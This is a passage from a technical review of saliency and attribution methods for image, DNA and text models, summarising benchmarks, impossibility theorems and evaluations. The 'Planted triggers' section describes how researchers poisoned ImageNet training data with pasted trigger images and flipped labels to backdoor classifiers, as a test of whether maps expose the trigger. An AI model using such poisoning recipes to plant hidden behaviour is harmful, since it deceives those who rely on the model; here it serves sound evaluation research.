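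The experiments used photographs of pets and flowers, and the table gives the results for pets. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of changing the input, and maximum sensitivity measures how much the map can change when the input changes slightly. The last column shows how similar each method's map stayed to its original after the images were altered to make Integrated Gradients give a misleading map.

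| Method | Infidelity, lower is better | Maximum sensitivity, lower is better | Similarity after the attack, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.65 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 4.30 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 1.86 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

The advantage on infidelity matters most, because a method could score perfectly on the other two measures by giving the same map for every image. The attack also targeted the straight-line path, so it was bound to favor a method that uses a different path. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their method.

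Their setup also favoured the manifold path. They trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the images along the path resembled the classifiers' training data. They also put the black and white baselines on the manifold by adding plain black and white images to the autoencoder's training data.

A realistic path still doesn't guarantee realistic scores. Suppose all realistic inputs lie on the curve x₂ = x₁², and compare the models x₁x₂ and x₁³, which give the same output everywhere on that curve. Both outputs rise by 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

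| Model | Scores along the straight line | Scores along the curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁x₂ | (½, ½) | (⅓, ⅔) |
| x₁³ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The curve keeps every intermediate input realistic, but each score still uses a derivative that measures the effect of changing one element by itself, so the two models get different maps. Also projecting each gradient onto the tangent space would make the maps identical without changing the totals.

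*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) presents a method for choosing the path without an image generator. The method measures distance using the derivatives of the network being explained, so a step counts as long if it changes the output a lot. The shortest path under this measure avoids unnecessary rises and falls in the output. On the paper's benchmarks, it gave more faithful maps than Integrated Gradients. The images along it need not be realistic, however, so the method is an alternative to the manifold restriction.

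### Testing whether the generator helps

Several later methods take their paths from diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into images step by step. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods replace both the black baseline with noise and the straight line with a curved path. Any improvement could come from either change.

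For a fixed baseline and input, curving the path can change how the scores are distributed among pixels, but not their total, which always equals the difference between the two outputs. If the model adds up separate effects of each pixel, the individual scores don't change either. Kavak and Wachinger also examined methods based on optimal transport, which pairs noise images with photographs so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible. The exact solution moves each noise image to its photograph in a straight line, so a perfect version of such a method is Integrated Gradients with a particular noise image as its baseline.

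To separate the two effects, they ran a flow model and a diffusion model backward to find the noise corresponding to each photograph, then removed one component at a time. They first straightened the path, then gave each photograph another photograph's noise, and finally used fresh random noise with no generator. They tested this with two classifiers on three datasets of 1,000 to 1,480 photographs.

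With the diffusion model, straightening the path improved the maps in 33 of 48 statistical comparisons and made them worse in 3. With the flow model, the straight path was better in 10 comparisons and the curved path in 13, with no clear difference in the other 25. Swapping the noise between photographs improved the maps in 33 of 96 comparisons and made them worse in 7, so using the noise found for a particular photograph gave no advantage.

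This table gives average results for the complete methods. The deletion score tracks the class probability as the highest-scoring pixels are removed, and class similarity compares the maps for two classes.

| Method | Deletion score, lower is better | Pointing game, higher is better | Class similarity, lower is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black baseline, straight line | 0.264 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
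| Flow model | 0.136 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| Diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
| One random noise baseline, straight line | 0.127 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| Average over 16 random noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Random noise did at least as well as either generator on all three measures, and averaging over 16 noise images did better still but took 16 times the computation. Noise may have beaten the black baseline on the deletion test partly because the test replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is closer to the average of the noise than to black. This can't explain why plain noise matched the generators, because the generators' baselines were noise too.

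Kavak and Wachinger also reviewed DiffIG, which trains a predictor of its own test score and uses that predictor to guide the path. They reported that it kept 96% to 99% of its best score when its designers switched the guidance off, and that most of the benefit came from averaging over many paths.

These results are strong evidence against using paths from flow and diffusion models to improve attribution. They don't show whether the paths of Zaher and colleagues help, because those paths move through an autoencoder's latent space, and Kavak and Wachinger did not test methods of that kind.

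### What the constraint contributes to the map

One objection to all these restrictions is that the map mixes the network's behavior with the effects of the constraint. For example, half of the score in the projected map for the model x₁ comes from the fact that the thermometers always agree. Someone looking at the map couldn't tell this model from one that averages the readings.

Bordt and colleagues found a more striking example on MNIST32. Without using the classifier, they ranked pixels by how much of a change to each pixel alone lay in the tangent space. They then removed pixels according to this ranking and trained new networks on the resulting images. In this test, the ranking identified important pixels better than any of the four gradient-based methods. On such data, a good autoencoder can produce a convincing map of the pixels that are important to a classifier without using that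 classifier.

One reply is that an unrestricted gradient also rests on an assumption, that each pixel can change independently. That assumption is of little use to a doctor who wants to know how a diagnosis would change if a patient's lungs looked slightly different. For this kind of question, it is correct to give each thermometer half of the score, because neither reading can change alone.

Bordt and colleagues reply that a map should be related both to the data, which alignment measures, and to the model, which tests such as parameter randomization can check. A random tangent direction meets only the first requirement. Researchers can test whether a restricted map depends on the model by keeping the autoencoder fixed and replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones. If the map still shows a clear object, the autoencoder is probably supplying it.

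The discarded part of the map can also be useful. It is five times as large for the model 3x₁ − 2x₂ as for the model x₁. This difference doesn't matter while the thermometers agree, but it shows that 3x₁ − 2x₂ would make much larger errors if one thermometer failed.

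## How well the maps reveal what a model relies on

People usually compute a saliency map to answer a question about a model, such as whether a classifier relies on a watermark. Researchers can test whether maps help with this by training a model to use a chosen cue and checking whether the maps show it. In such tests, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT have mostly done poorly on photographs, though DeepLIFT has done well on DNA and text. The main tests did not include Excitation Backpropagation.

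### Planted triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model so that a particular trigger in the input produces a chosen output. *What Do You See?* (2020) tests explanation methods by checking whether their maps mark the trigger. If a stamp on a photograph makes the model misclassify it, the model is relying on the stamp, so a good map should mark it.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used this idea to compare 16 attribution methods. They pasted small pictures onto one in every 3,000 ImageNet training photographs, changed each altered photograph's label to the class its picture was meant to trigger, and trained a ResNet50 on the altered dataset. Adding a smiley face then made the network classify a photograph as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time, and adding a strawberry made it classify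 a red wolf as a goose 92.0% of the time. They planted the same triggers in a VGG-19. For 100 photographs with triggers, they measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the trigger's true position and each method's map, and did the same for the output of a simple edge detector.

Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient and four methods that alter the input did modestly better on average. The rest, including DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, did not.

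The measure is harsh, however. Each trigger covered about 8% of the image, and a map that marked only a tenth of the trigger and nothing else would have a correlation of 0.30, though anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. The measure also penalizes mixed signs, so a DeepLIFT map with equally strong positive and negative scores on the trigger and zeros elsewhere would have a correlation of zero. The plain gradient may have had an advantage because the software library that Casper and colleagues used returns its absolute values by default.

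Casper and colleagues also compared the maps by their average distance from the correct answer. Some methods slightly beat the edge detector, but nearly all did worse than a blank map, which scores well because it is right about the 92% of pixels outside the trigger. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) warns that such comparisons also depend on how researchers process the maps and which of the model's outputs they explain. The exact ranking of methods therefore matters less than the general finding that most maps did not clearly single out a trigger that controlled the answer.

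The test was easier than real debugging in that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly and every test photograph contained one. A user who has no image with the trigger can't discover it from a map.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, devised another test with a known answer. They arranged several pictures in a grid and gave each its own classification head, which the other pictures could not influence. When a map explains one head's output, any score it gives to another picture is therefore wrong. But a method that follows the network's connections back to the pixels passes automatically, because its signal can't reach an input that isn't connected to the output. The test is more useful for methods that stop at a coarser layer or alter the input.

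### Whether people notice the fault

A map can mark the pixels a model relies on without helping the user. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) tested this by training a network to tell birds from dogs on images in which the background predicted the class. The maps assigned importance to the background, so they contained the evidence a user would need.

They then asked 54 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for sale, some of which were faulty. Participants saw each classifier's predictions with maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) summarizes the results for four faults: unfamiliar kinds of input, wrong training labels, a spurious cue, and random weights in the top layer. People relied on the predictions rather than the maps for every fault except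 the spurious cue, where they were unsure about the model but did not reject it outright.

Mislabelled training examples were even harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network twice, once with the correct label for an example and once with a wrong one, and compared the two maps of that example. The maps looked similar for every method, so a user could not have told from them which label was wrong. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* replaced the human participants with a trained network and got a similar result. Given saliency maps, this simulated user was right only 50% to 65% of the time, while the classifier's prediction alone was enough to detect the fault.

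In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on artifacts, such as a tag or a slight blur of the background, and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know about the artifact. The explanations were ineffective, especially for the blur, which has no location for a map to mark. The maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artifact when it didn't. A user who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model uses it without a further check, such as removing the tag and running the model again.

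### Removing pixels and retraining

Tests that delete a map's highest-scoring pixels have a weakness. The altered images look unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall because they are unfamiliar rather than because important information is gone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced the remove-and-retrain test, known as ROAR, to separate the two causes. It has four steps:

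1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, from 10% up to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random pixels were replaced.

Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should remove information needed for the task, so a network retrained on the altered images should be less accurate than one retrained after random removal. Guided Backpropagation failed this test with ResNet50 on three sets of photographs. Networks trained without its top-ranked pixels were generally more accurate than those trained without randomly chosen ones. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients also failed. Retraining proved necessary, since a new network still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet after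 a random 90% of the pixels were removed, compared with about 77% on intact images.

The test itself may partly explain why Guided Backpropagation did worse than random. Replacing the outlines the method marks with a uniform colour can leave the object's shape visible, and the new network can learn to recognize that shape. Replacing random pixels doesn't leave such an outline. In the smaller test by Kim and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Guided Backpropagation did very slightly better than random.

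A correct map can also do badly on this test. If a model uses only the first of the two thermometers that always agree, a faithful map gives that thermometer the whole score, but a new model trained without it would use the second and lose no accuracy. The remove-and-retrain results are therefore mainly evidence that guided maps are poor at finding the pixels a task requires. Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient in Binder and colleagues' blurring test, which involved no retraining.

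### What scores that add up can't tell a user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can't reliably answer two simple questions about a model:

- Would the output rise or fall if this input increased a little?
- Does the output respond to small changes in this input at all?

A rejected loan applicant might ask the first, and someone who suspects that a classifier uses a watermark might ask the second.

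The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

Three models with a single input show the problem. The baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 1.

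| Model | Change in output from baseline | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2x − 2ReLU(x − ½) | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 3x − 4ReLU(x − ½) | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness makes the score 1 for all three models, because x is the only input and must account for the whole change. Anyone who sees only the score therefore has to give the same answer for all three. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such models exist for any input and any score if the model class is flexible enough, as ReLU networks are. For any rule a user applies to the scores, there are models on which the rule does no better than guessing. The plain gradient is 1, 0 and −1 for the three models here, so it answers both questions correctly for small enough changes.

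The theorem concerns the worst case, which trained networks might not reach. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the real effect with what the scores suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. Each image test changed only a single pixel, so the results are weak evidence about whether a map can locate a whole object.

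They did not discuss DeepLIFT, which doesn't fit the theorem exactly. In ReLU networks it is complete, because of summation-to-delta, but it isn't always linear. For example, the networks f and g from the discussion of implementation invariance always give the same output, so x₁ + f − g always equals x₁. At (3, 1), linearity requires scores of (3, 0), but the Rescale rule gives (2.5, 0.5). The conclusion still holds for DeepLIFT. The proof needs only models whose output depends on one input, like those in the table. If a network has no connections from the other inputs, DeepLIFT must give that input the whole change, as Integrated Gradients does.

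The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation or Excitation Backpropagation, whose scores needn't add up to the change in output. This isn't an advantage, because both can give the same map for networks that differ in a negative output weight. Sarpong and Commey describe the result too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties. The theorem limits what users can infer from complete and linear methods, and it doesn't apply to the gradient.

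Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. This always works in principle but can be slow. For example, they consider ten pixels under a possible watermark and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. They estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms.

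*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when the features are strongly correlated. In the example of the two thermometers, one accurate model may rely only on the first and another only on the second, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse if retraining turns one into the other.

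### DNA and text

The best evidence for DeepLIFT comes from genomics, where researchers use it to find motifs that control genes. The original simulation showed that this could work, and *Base-Resolution Models of Transcription-Factor Binding Reveal Soft Motif Syntax* (2021), by Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, applied DeepLIFT to real data. They trained a convolutional network, BPNet, to predict where the proteins Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 bind to DNA in mouse stem cells. They then computed DeepLIFT scores for each letter across the genome, collected the high-scoring stretches and grouped similar ones. The groups included the known motifs of these proteins.

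They then ran BPNet on altered sequences to see how the motifs affected one another. It predicted that a Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind nearby, but that a Nanog motif helps Sox2 much less. To test this, they used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change a few letters in the DNA of living cells. Breaking the Sox2 motif reduced Nanog binding as well, while breaking the Nanog motif had little effect on Sox2. The experiment confirmed the network's prediction rather than the DeepLIFT scores, but the researchers had found the motifs by using those scores to pick out the few letters to examine.

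Saliency maps are easier to use on DNA than on photographs for several reasons. A letter at a given position means something by itself. Motifs are short and recur thousands of times, so noise in single maps averages out when researchers group similar stretches. Shuffled sequences provide a reasonable reference, and it is easy to remove the part of the gradient that corresponds to impossible changes to the sequence. Researchers can also change any letter and run the network again to check the score the map gave it. Most importantly, they use the maps to suggest hypotheses that they then test, so a wrong map wastes time but needn't lead to a wrong conclusion.

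In *Evaluating Neural Network Explanation Methods Using Hybrid Documents and Morphosyntactic Agreement* (2018), Poerner, Schütze and Roth tested explanation methods on text. They combined sentences from different documents into new documents and had a classifier predict the topic of each. If it predicted "medicine", the word that the explanation method scored highest should have come from a document about medicine. In a second test, a network predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the highest score should have fallen on the verb's subject. They tested several kinds of recurrent network and a convolutional one. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and their own variant of LIME did best overall, and they recommended all three for language tasks.

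These tests require a method to pick one word from a fairly short list, so it can succeed even if most of its scores are inaccurate. Like the pointing game, they also rely on the assumption that the network uses the evidence a person would. This assumption is safer for mixed documents than for photographs, because the words from the other documents are mostly evidence for other topics. It is less certain for the verbs, since a network could get the grammatical number from another word in the sentence.

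### Evaluations of current vision models

Larger and more accurate networks don't seem to give better maps. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 image classifiers with between 7 million and 303 million parameters on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays, all with the relevant region outlined. For a region of K pixels, the score was the share of the map's K highest-ranked pixels that lay inside it. As a baseline, a random ranking would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the region covers. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 11 classifiers.

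| Images | Random ranking | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | about 0.30 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.31–0.46 |
| X-rays, COVID-19 | about 0.18 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.20–0.35 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | about 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients were only a little better than chance on the pets, even though nearly all the classifiers were almost perfect. Model size made little difference. The gradient scored 0.32 on the pets for a vision transformer with 303 million parameters and 0.34 for one with 86 million.

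For collapsed lungs, the classifiers were fairly accurate, but the maps hardly located the injury. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the classifiers may rely on something outside the outlined region. The maps may equally be wrong about what the classifiers use, or the region, only 1.4% of the image, may be too small for this measure. Without a planted cue, nobody knows what the classifiers used, so the scores can't show which explanation is correct. The comparison also didn't include any of the three modified methods.

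The strongest recent results come from methods that don't use a backward pass. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an image into regions and search for the few that are enough to produce a given answer, running the model on a masked image each time. They tested this on models that answer questions about pictures. In one test, they restored regions to a blank image, most important first, and tracked the probability of the answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on questions the model had got wrong, an existing search averaged 0.81 but needed about 4,000 runs of the model per image. The two methods without such a search each averaged 0.37.

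This comparison favours the search, because the search maximizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures. A second result is harder to attribute to the scoring. When Gu and colleagues showed the model only the regions chosen by their new search, it corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers, compared with 196 for the better of the two other methods. The search shows which part of the picture would have led to the right answer, but not what led the model to the wrong one.
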